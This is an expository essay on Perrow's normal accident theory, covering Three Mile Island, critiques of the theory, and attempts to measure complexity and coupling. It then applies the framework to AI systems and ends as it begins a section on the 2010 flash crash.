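# Normal accident theory and AI in tightly coupled systems

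## Perrow's theory and the accident at Three Mile Island

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* to explain why serious accidents happen in hazardous technology such as nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. He argued that in some systems, however carefully people run them, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread faster than anyone can stop them. He called the result a normal accident. The thesis has had critics from the start, among them researchers on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the number of opportunities for them would suggest.

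The theory matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because firms now connect AI models to markets, power grids, computer networks and one another. Perrow's claim concerns how the parts of a system interact, so if he was right, improving each part, including the AI models, may leave much of the danger in place. He came to the idea through the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. He prepared a paper on the accident's organizational side for the President's Commission that investigated it, and in 1981 he published the article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*.

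### What happened on 28 March 1979

The plant stood near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Its second reactor, TMI-2, heated water in a closed, high-pressure loop called the primary system. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate, non-nuclear loop, whose steam drove the turbine. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a mechanical or electrical fault at about 4 a.m. stopped the main feedwater pumps, which supplied water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.

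A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the products of fission continue to decay. The plant therefore had a backup, the auxiliary feedwater system, but closed valves blocked both of its lines. In *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, the NRC listed this first among six human, design and mechanical failures.

Pressure in the primary system rose at once. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure, opened as it should, but stuck open instead of closing once the pressure had fallen. The control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water escaped through it as steam. Alarms were ringing, but nobody on shift recognized a loss of coolant.

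The operators needed to know whether water still covered the core, but no instrument measured that. The designers had not fitted one because the reactor vessel is always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which was high.

The operators then took two steps that made the accident much worse. The stuck valve had lowered the pressure so far that the reactor coolant pumps began to vibrate, so the operators switched them off. Emergency cooling water also threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which operators call "going solid" and try to avoid, so they cut back the flow. The core overheated because it had neither circulating water nor enough new water. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) says that more than half of the core melted, and credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident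 with saving the rest.

Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health. Perrow worried about how close the plant had come to breaching its containment and what explanation people would accept for the accident.

Within two months of the accident, Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, said that one valve had failed, that the system was designed to handle such a failure, and that the operators had not followed the correct procedure. Perrow rejected this explanation in a 1981 article. He argued that several pieces of equipment had failed, the design had a major error, and the operators had done what at least some experts had earlier said they should do. The company's own specialists at the site found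 the accident mysterious as it happened. Perrow also noticed that the owner gains from blaming one part or one person, because it can replace the part or retrain the person and keep the plant running. The owner has no such repair if the cause is the complexity of the whole system.

### Two kinds of accident, and what produces them

Perrow's main distinction comes from this disagreement. A component failure accident follows from the failure of one part, or of several parts linked in a foreseeable sequence. A system accident, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, comes from several failures or actions interacting in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. Parts here include design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment, so a badly written manual can be a failed part, just as a valve can.

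Perrow counted four failures at TMI-2. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have easily handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

Perrow used the label "system accident" sparingly. In the encyclopedia entry, he reviews the best-known disasters of the years after the book (the space shuttle *Challenger*, the chemical plant at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*) and denies that any of them was truly a system accident. In each, he says, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents and, in his view, preventable.

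Two properties make system accidents possible. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) illustrates it with a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and flowed faster, then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, which ignited. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The tank could affect the engine room because the two were close together, though no designer had planned a connection between them.

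Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which belong to the expected sequence of production or are at least easy to foresee. A crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows what will happen next. A system can be very complicated and still mostly linear, like a factory for fighter aircraft. Even the most complex systems have few complex interactions, and Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree. He lists several things that increase it, including physical closeness, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and indirect information. TMI-2 had a clear case of indirect information, because its operators inferred the water level in one vessel from the level in another, and the inference held only while nothing was wrong.

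Tight coupling, the second property, is a lack of slack between parts, so that a change in one quickly and unavoidably changes others. Slack is spare time, capacity or alternatives that let people absorb a disturbance before it spreads. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method leads to the product. During recovery, people in a loosely coupled system can improvise substitutes, while those in a tightly coupled one depend largely on the buffers and backups its designers planned. Some improvisation is still possible in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool a core. One failed rather quickly, but the other ran for days, until the water circulated naturally.

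Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. These are his placements for four familiar cases:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, the rest may follow with disastrous results, but engineers understand why, so this is a component failure accident. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a dean can withdraw a bad decision and a colleague can take an absent teacher's class. On an assembly line, a stoppage in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Of these four systems, only the nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, so failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same category as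 nuclear plants.

A system's position on the chart can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and Perrow thought that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become less so. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail around the world and cause one another to fail. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems best, and that the links between such systems may be looser than he and others had supposed. This qualification is important for the AI cases because many of them involve several systems owned by different companies.

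### Why more safety devices and tighter control may not help

Perrow objected to the usual response to an accident, which is to add an alarm, a backup pump, or another check, because each addition is a new part that can fail and interact with the others. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied common-mode failures, in which parts thought to be independent fail simultaneously because they share a cause. Engineers add redundant components to guard against such failures, but Hagen found that the added complexity was their main source.

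The standard example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside it as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow's publisher, in its summary of *Normal Accidents*, adds Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. (This fits with his refusal to call Chernobyl a system accident. A safety measure can help to cause an accident of either kind.)

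In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell the Fermi case and find the argument about redundancy "very compelling", but deny that it supports Perrow's conclusion. They say redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. An engineer can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, or separate processes that do not need to be connected. Several of these steps make a system simpler. Other measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the accident.

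This is a fair correction to the idea that safety work always adds complexity, but less so to Perrow's practical advice, because he too recommended simpler and looser designs. The remaining difference is largely about cost. Designs are often complex and tightly coupled because somebody wanted the output they provide. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that were reportedly more forgiving than the American type but far less efficient. The American type came from the nuclear navy, whose reactors were smaller and safer, and the power companies scaled the design up to save money.

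Perrow's other argument is about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need centralized control, with set responses that everyone follows at once, because things happen fast and in a fixed order and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complex interactions call for decentralized control. The people closest to the equipment are the most likely to make sense of several small failures that no manual describes, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at the same time, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. The accident at TMI-2 shows the danger of centralized control. The operators cut back the cooling water because they had been trained to, and their training was based on a picture of the reactor that did not fit the accident. But if every shift had been free to improvise,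 the industry would have had to accept many worse improvisations on ordinary nights. Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would bring inefficiency.

Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies. His argument applies only to systems that are complex, tightly coupled and able to cause a catastrophe, such as killing hundreds of people at once or contaminating large areas of land. He wanted society to abandon such systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign includes decoupling, which means putting slack or a barrier between parts. His example was the pools of spent nuclear fuel that sit on top of power plants for no engineering reason. The book's closing passage, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, states the advice as commands: "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities", redesign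 this, regulate this.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

This drastic recommendation depends on what Perrow meant when he called accidents inevitable. The word has a weak sense and a strong sense, and it is easy to mistake proof of the weak one for proof of the strong one.

Suppose that every plant of some type has the same chance *p* of a serious accident each year, and that the plants are independent of one another. The chance of at least one accident among *N* plants in *T* years is then

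1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*).

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate for real reactors, that each of 400 plants has a 0.1% chance of an accident every year. Over ten years, or 4,000 plant-years, the chance of no accident is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, which is about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one is about 98%. The chance at any single plant over a forty-year working life is only about 4%, so each plant manager can truthfully expect never to see an accident.

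However, this calculation does not involve complexity or coupling. The same 98% applies to any hazard with the same fixed rate, including a linear system such as a dam. The calculation also gives no reason to give up on safety work, because if engineers cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the 98% falls to 33%, and at 0.001% it falls to 4%.

Perrow meant something stronger. He wrote in *Normal Accidents* that the term "normal accident" expresses "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency", and compared it with death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, interprets him as saying that in some settings a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever steps people take. In terms of rates, the strong claim is that adding safety devices cannot lower *p* very much.

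Suppose each plant has a 0.08% yearly chance of a component failure accident and a 0.02% yearly chance of a system accident. Even if a safety programme prevented every component failure accident, the 400 plants would still have a 55% chance of at least one accident in ten years. If the programme worked by adding devices, it might also make system accidents more likely. On this reading, Perrow is claiming that the accident rate has a floor high enough to matter. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true for one technology and false for another.

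A rough count of coincidences suggests what the minimum accident rate depends on. If a system has *n* parts and each has a small, independent chance *q* of being faulty at a given moment, the expected number of pairs that are faulty together is roughly *n*²*q*²/2. Better maintenance that halves *q* cuts this number to a quarter, so care is especially effective against accidents that need two failures at once. Doubling the number of parts multiplies it by four and cancels the gain. The estimate is crude because most pairs of parts cannot affect each other, and if a shared cause disables several parts together, it is far too low. Still, it shows why greater care and added complexity can offset each other, with neither effect necessarily the larger. Perrow accepted part of this argument, writing that pressure to produce increases the number of small failures and therefore the opportunities for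 them to interact. If so, relieving the pressure should reduce them.

The record since 1979 offers a partial test. In the 1981 article, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before TMI-2. He forecast about sixteen more in the next five years, or 400 plant-years of operation, which is a rate of 4% per plant-year. The forecast is hard to score because the count depends on the definition of a near accident, but severe accidents are easier to count. The NRC still describes TMI-2 as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, on a page it last reviewed in October 2025. If only seventy plants had run since 1979, roughly the number Perrow mentioned in 1981, they would have accumulated more than 3,200 plant-years. If each plant had a 0.1% chance per year of another accident on that scale, the probability of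 having none in that time would be about 4%. The true American rate for such accidents has therefore probably been lower than 0.1% per plant-year.

The NRC credits better instruments, new operator training, at least two resident inspectors for each plant, and programmes for sharing operating experience, all changes made after the accident. Perrow's defenders can answer that a low rate is not zero, and that luck also affects how far an accident goes. Perrow made the point about luck in discussing Bhopal. The US government counted seventeen releases in America over twenty years with the same catastrophic potential, but in none of them were the wind, the nearby population and the lack of warning all as bad as at Bhopal. The long quiet period does not refute the idea of a floor on the accident rate, but it limits how high that floor can be for nuclear power, and a lower floor is a weaker reason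 to abandon the technology.

### Hopkins's objection: the warnings were there

*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) observes that Perrow's theory seems to fit relatively few accidents, and that Three Mile Island is the exemplary one. Hopkins then argues that the theory does not fit Three Mile Island either, because management failures, above all failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He also thinks that Perrow wanted to move the blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

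The objection rests on precursors, events that must occur for a given accident to happen but that have not led to one so far. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls each precursor both a test of a system's defences and an opportunity to learn, and uses Three Mile Island as an example. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) even call the accident an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland.

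Perrow's own 1981 article contains the most damaging details. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. Operators saw the pressurizer reading rise and cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at TMI-2 later did. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. Kelley, an engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, investigated, warned his company about the operators' mistake, and proposed telling every plant that had the same equipment. His superior, Dunn, took the matter up, and a memo slowly reached the customer service division. After months without a reply, an engineer met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said offhandedly something to the effect that there was no problem, but the engineer could not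 tell which of two problems he meant. The memo went out to the plants only after the accident.

A second warning came from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that was thinking of buying a similar reactor. In a long report, he described the dynamics of the accident before it happened. The NRC had the report by November 1977. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that they had already considered these matters.

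Engineers at the company that designed the reactor had foreseen the central interaction in the accident, and one of them had investigated a case of it at another plant. This counts against Perrow's classification of Three Mile Island as a system accident, if a system accident is one that designers and operators did not foresee.

Perrow knew all this and answered that such signals are warnings "only in retrospect". American plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and the NRC had no reasonable system for analysing them. At that rate, some 3,000 arrived between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The manager at Babcock and Wilcox insisted that communication had not failed. His office had given the memo a low priority because other work looked more urgent, some of it required by new safety standards. A circular might not have saved the reactor either.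 The operators would have had to recall it during an emergency and, harder still, recognize that they were in the kind of accident it described. Perrow later added that investigators who find conditions A and B at a plant that had an accident blame the accident on them, but nobody inspects the plants where A and B were also present and nothing happened.

The point about method is good and applies to much writing about disasters. The argument about the flood of reports is weaker, because the Davis-Besse warning was not lost among them. Someone noticed it, understood it and argued for it over many months, but it got no further than a few identifiable people. The trade journal NEI Magazine treats the industry's response to Davis-Besse as the most notorious of its blind spots. Hopkins therefore seems to have the stronger argument about this particular accident, because an ordinary improvement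 in how one company handled memos could well have prevented it.

Perrow's fallback position, stated in 2001, is that the people who ran the plant did not appear to have tried very hard, but that an accident was eventually inevitable even if they had. Some other combination of failures would have occurred, one that nobody had noticed beforehand as Kelley had noticed this one. Hopkins's evidence does not refute this, since it concerns only one combination, but Three Mile Island can no longer serve as proof of it either. The fallback repeats the strong claim about the floor, which only accident rates across many systems can support.

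### The question for AI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and takes a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or placing orders, towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Alignment means that an AI model pursues what its developers or users intend, within the limits they set. A model-level guarantee is a proven or well-tested claim about how one model behaves over a stated range of inputs, for instance that it refuses a certain kind of request in at least 999 out of 1,000 test cases.

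In Perrow's terms the model is a part, and a model-level guarantee is a claim about that part's reliability. Such a guarantee helps prevent component failure accidents, where one bad model causes harm in a way that people can trace in advance. It is much less clear how much it helps prevent system accidents. The operators at TMI-2 had the human equivalent of alignment, in that they wanted what their employer wanted and acted as they had been trained to act, yet they cut back the cooling water. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can also happen when no part has failed, because working parts can interact in an unsafe way. A guarantee may also not hold for inputs outside the range it was designed for. Reading the core's water level from the pressurizer was reliable in all the conditions the designers had planned for, but it misled the operators once other failures had taken the plant outside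 those conditions.

A system-level catastrophe is very large harm produced by a system of models, software, people and institutions. Could even a perfect guarantee about one model set an upper limit on the probability or size of such a catastrophe, or must any limit come from the slack and barriers around the model?

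## Measuring complexity and coupling, in oil refineries and in AI

Engineers could more easily judge how much danger comes from a model's surroundings if they could measure interactive complexity and tight coupling, but Perrow gave no units for either. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, his chart cannot explain the accidents, because his impression of their frequency influenced where he placed each system. He thought a real test would need systems he had not already classified and more rigorous concepts.

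### Wolf's study of refineries

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University attempted to test the theory on American oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that very few people had tested it since 1984. Refineries are well suited to such a test because their layouts vary but they all handle flammable or toxic materials, so differences in their accident records do not simply reflect differences between industries.

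Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes how Wolf measured the complexity of oil refineries. He treated each refinery as a hierarchy of units, links and nodes. A unit carries out one process. Links are the pipes that carry raw material, by-products, finished products and waste. Nodes are the points where pipes and units meet, and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From the number of each, and from knowledge of how refineries work, Wolf calculated an index representing the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Such counts rise very quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

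Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

Wolf's follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), focused on coupling. It studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and treated each refinery's resources as a factor associated with coupling. The link is plausible because money can buy slack, such as a spare pump or an extra operator on the night shift. Wolf found a relationship between resources and accidental releases with a p-value of .01. If no relationship existed, chance alone would produce one at least this strong in about one in a hundred such studies. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the manufacturing process.

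Size could explain the correlation between complexity and accidents in refineries. A larger plant tends to score higher on an index built from units, pipes and junctions, and it also has more places to leak. If each of *n* parts leaks at a rate *λ*, the expected number of leaks is *nλ*, which doubles when the number of parts doubles, even if no failure affects another. Perrow's theory implies that if interactions cause a large share of the releases, releases per part should also rise as plants get larger, because the number of possible pairs of faults grows faster than the number of parts. Comparing releases per part across plants of different sizes would help to separate the two explanations.

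The outcome also includes accidents outside the theory's scope. A release from one corroded pipe is a component failure accident, but it adds as much to the total as a release that began with several failures interacting unexpectedly. The effect of resources is ambiguous too. A refinery with a larger budget can buy slack, but it can also replace worn valves sooner and train its staff better, which would reduce releases without changing the coupling. Accidents also cost money, so having more releases could be what leaves a refinery with fewer resources.

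If more resources do lead to fewer releases, that counts against Perrow's strong claim that the accident rate has a floor. Perrow could reply that the money paid for looser coupling, which he recommended.

### Sammarco's graph of a lighting system

John Sammarco worked on mining safety at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Mines had begun to use driverless vehicles and other computerized machinery, and between 1995 and 2001 the authorities recorded 11 computer-related incidents in American mines and 71 in Australian mines. In 2005 he published a way to measure a system's complexity from its written requirements, before the system is built.

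Sammarco drew the requirements as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. One of his measures is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the graph. It equals the number of arrows minus the number of nodes, plus two. Four variables in a row need three arrows, so they score 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. His example of a nonlinear system has four variables and seven arrows, and scores 5. A row of a thousand variables would still score 1, so the measure distinguishes a long chain from a system whose parts can affect each other in many ways. Other measures count the arrows that leave a node, because a variable that many others depend on could cause a common-mode failure.

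Sammarco tested 15 such measures on a simulated system for controlling office lights. Thirty-two volunteers used a more complex version and a simpler version for the same three sets of tasks, then rated each on a five-point scale. He discarded the answers of four people who had given almost everything top marks, which contradicted what observers had seen. The median rating for predictability was about 2.5 for the complex version and between 4.4 and 5.0 for the simpler one. Five of the 15 measures passed his threshold of a 0.25 correlation with the volunteers' ratings. A form of cyclomatic complexity had the strongest correlation, at 0.54.

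This shows that a graph can capture something users notice, but, as Sammarco acknowledged, it does not show that the graph can predict accidents. He also studied only one system, with a fairly uniform group of volunteers, many of whom had technical jobs. All three attributes he took from Perrow (interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls) concern complexity, so the study does not measure coupling. A more basic limitation is that requirements contain the connections designers intended, while Perrow worried most about unintended ones. For example, a graph of the requirements for the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have no arrow from the oil tank to the engine room.

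### What would count against the theory

Better measures are of little use if no result could contradict the theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it does not appear to be falsifiable. A system with a clean record could still have an accident, and analysts can decide whether an event counts as a normal accident by choosing where to draw the system's boundary. Suppose a power cut stops a pump and an operator misreads the alarm. An analyst who treats the pump as the system would find only a loss of power, while one who includes the whole plant and its staff would find several interacting failures. Silvast and Kelman still support teaching the theory and using it in design, because even if it is a truism, society does not act as if it were true.

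The point about clean records is right if the theory says only that an accident will happen some day. But a claim about rates can be tested against evidence, as the American nuclear record since 1979 shows. Reasoning from a clean record assumes that the system stays the same, so an AI company that replaces its model every few months cannot simply add the old model's clean record to the new one's.

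Leveson and colleagues argue that existing evidence counts against Perrow. If he were right, they say, the industries he called complex and tightly coupled would have the highest accident rates, but commercial aviation has a very low one, and mining, which is relatively low on his chart, has always been dangerous. This comparison is weaker than it looks because mines and airliners have very different hazards, and Leveson and colleagues themselves say that comparing the likelihood of accidents makes sense only for similar ones. They also count oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow rated low in complexity and coupling, although he grouped chemical plants with nuclear plants.

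Leveson and colleagues want engineers to classify systems by their actual design, not by their industry, and this proposal is better than their evidence. Perrow called space missions tightly coupled, for instance, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Wolf's study partly does what they propose, since he scored individual refineries within one industry.

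In a fair test, researchers would fix the boundary of each system in advance. Engineers would score each design for complexity and coupling without knowing its accident record, and other people would sort the accidents into component failure accidents and system accidents without knowing the scores. It would count against the theory if, among systems of similar size and hazard, the complex and tightly coupled ones had no more system accidents than the rest. It would also count against the theory if added safety devices kept reducing system accidents in designs that stayed just as complex and tightly coupled.

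### Three attempts to apply the theory to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) claims that emerging AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria. His evidence for complexity is mostly that trained networks are opaque. People often cannot explain why a network produced a particular output, and they cannot test it in every situation it will meet. Like other software, AI programs contain bugs, on average 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code according to estimates he cites. His evidence for coupling is that AI systems often act too fast for a person to stop them, especially when they compete with one another, as in stock market crashes caused by trading algorithms.

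Maas adds that AI suffers from common-mode failures, in which several parts fail together from one cause. But he describes a problem of diagnosis, the difficulty of telling whether a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attack caused an error. He is more convincing about near misses. Operators may not recognize a near accident involving an AI system, so they may get few of the warnings that other industries learn from.

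Maas does not think a human supervisor is enough protection. He uses the case of Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 to show how people can approve a machine's mistakes out of habit. He proposes making AI less opaque or less tightly coupled, limiting its speed and freedom of action outside the setting it was built for, and using varied designs so that one flaw does not affect them all. He also wants organizations to share incident reports.

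Maas allows two exceptions. The first is when slow human institutions carry out the decision, which gives officials time to notice an error, as when a court uses a program's assessment of a defendant in sentencing. The second is when everyone involved wants safe operation, so that even rivals may share what they learn. He thinks this is true of healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure. He thinks neither exception holds in fierce competition, especially in war.

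The exception for slow institutions suggests that coupling depends on what surrounds the model. But time helps only if somebody uses it to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved. That harm took time to develop. A shared interest in safety changes neither complexity nor coupling, but it may help people learn from failures and so reduce the accident rate. This is closer to what researchers on high-reliability organizations argue.

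*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns the theory into a scoring method. For each thing an AI component controls, an analyst grades the coupling and the complexity of the interactions, and a table converts the two grades into a risk of system accident, from low to catastrophic. The analyst also estimates whether people could intervene in time. This depends on the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how easily people can observe the system, how much attention they pay to it, and whether they can correct a fault.

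They try the method on a robot vacuum cleaner and rate it a medium risk, with a maximum damage of a few hundred dollars. In a footnote, they add that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, which was more harm than they had thought possible. They also grade Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech. They give it the highest grade, "catastrophic", although the worst harm they list is damage to Microsoft's reputation. They graded Tay after it failed, so the grade may be circular, as Perrow's chart may be. The failure also looks fairly simple, because the program learned from users and repeated the abuse they fed it. That is closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident.

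Williams and Yampolskiy recommend monitoring where the AI acts quickly and people can see little of what it is doing. Where operators could neither correct a fault nor shut the system down, they recommend a backup that doesn't use AI. If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, they would also reduce the complexity around the AI and add centralized control. Centralizing control may not help, however, because they also say it increases coupling.

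Bianchi and colleagues argue that AI models are complex because they are large and opaque. Their main example is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They also point out that older translation programs worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch errors, while newer ones use a single network. They concede that current AI models "are not tightly coupled", because few systems connect one model to another. They wrote this in 2022, before AI agents were in wide use, and expected coupling to increase as people joined models together. They add two features to Perrow's framework. AI is easily available, so many more groups can run it than could run a reactor, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

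Their example of a dangerous combination is a self-driving car with a language model that can operate the brakes and steering. They suggest having the user confirm on a screen before the car acts. This would add slack for a change of route, but there is no time to ask before emergency braking, and people may learn to press "yes" from habit, as Maas warned.

### An opaque model is not yet a complex system

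All three papers treat a model's opacity or internal complexity as a reason to expect normal accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy are the most careful because they also grade how the AI interacts with its surroundings. However, opacity is about whether people can understand how one part works, which is different from interactive complexity, or how parts affect one another.

Suppose a model sorts holiday photographs on a computer with no network connection. Nobody may be able to explain why it put a picture in a particular folder, but a mistake only puts a picture in the wrong place. If the owner then gives the same model access to email, a bank account and a calendar that other programs also read and change, a mistake can reach programs whose designers never considered it, and those programs' responses can return to the model as new input. The model is as opaque as before and has the same number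 of parameters, but the system has become much more interactively complex.

A system can also be complex even if its parts are simple. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was a simple device that engineers understood well, and Wolf's refineries scored high on complexity because of their pipes and junctions, not because components such as pumps were poorly understood.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of complexity because a parameter does not break and disturb its neighbours as a valve can, so 175 billion parameters are not 175 billion parts in Perrow's sense. When developers of translation software replace a series of programs with one network, they make the translation more opaque but leave fewer separate parts to interact. They also lose the checks between steps. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation program that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led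 to the arrest of an innocent man. This was a serious accident, but Perrow's theory isn't needed to explain it, because one part failed and people acted on its output.

Opacity still matters once a model has many connections. An operator who sees only a model's output has to rely on indirect information, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. An opaque part makes unexpected interactions harder to diagnose and so slower to stop. These papers therefore identify a real danger, but showing that an AI system is prone to normal accidents requires examining what the model is connected to.

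### What a measure for deployed AI would need

None of these authors measured complexity or coupling in a deployed AI system. Maas reasons from general features and calls for research into which sectors and applications are most prone to normal accidents. Bianchi and colleagues use their judgement to place present and future AI on Perrow's chart. Williams and Yampolskiy also rely on judgement, and warn that very fine grades of coupling would probably be arbitrary. Sammarco calculated his scores, but for a simulated lighting system without AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a wider lack of agreement about how to diagnose hazards in AI systems.

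Measuring complexity and coupling would first require deciding where the system's boundaries lie. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the boundaries between the AI, the system and the environment are a choice, and advise analysts to repeat the analysis with different boundaries. At a minimum, the analyst should list everything the model can read or change, including outside services and the people who act on its output.

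To measure interactive complexity, engineers would have to look for connections that are missing from the design documents. They could disturb one part of a test copy of the system at a time, such as by delaying a message or supplying a wrong value, and record what else changes. If operators tried to predict the effects beforehand, the share that nobody predicted would be a fairly direct measure of what Perrow meant. For example, if they predicted 40 of 50 effects, a fifth would be unexpected. The result would still be too low, because system accidents involve combinations of failures and this test disturbs only one part at a time. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, more than anyone is likely to test.

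Coupling is easier to express in numbers, at least in part, because much of it is about time. Let *H* be the time between an AI output and harm that people cannot undo, and let *R* be the time they need to notice the problem, understand it and stop it. The slack is *H* − *R*. If a program's order takes effect in a hundredth of a second and its supervisor needs five minutes, the slack is negative. If a court acts on a program's assessment after three weeks and a clerk needs two days to check it, the slack is 19 days. But if no clerk ever checks, *R* has no limit and there is no slack, which may be what happened with the food rations in India. A full measure would also have to include whether people have a substitute for the AI while it is switched off.

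Researchers would then need these scores for many deployments, and records of accidents and near misses, to test the theory on AI as Wolf tested it on refineries. Existing counts of AI incidents do not provide these data. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight, but did not separate system accidents from component failure accidents among the other 84. Companies would also have to repeat the measurements whenever they replaced a model or gave it a new tool, since either change can create connections the earlier tests did not cover.

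## The 2010 flash crash and AI in financial markets

The best-known candidate for a system accident in finance is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, although no news that day could explain it. The crash shows what can happen when automated traders react to one another faster than people can follow. It was not an AI accident, because the trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Exchanges record the time, price and size of every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a market accident almost second by second.

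### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and the main joint report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

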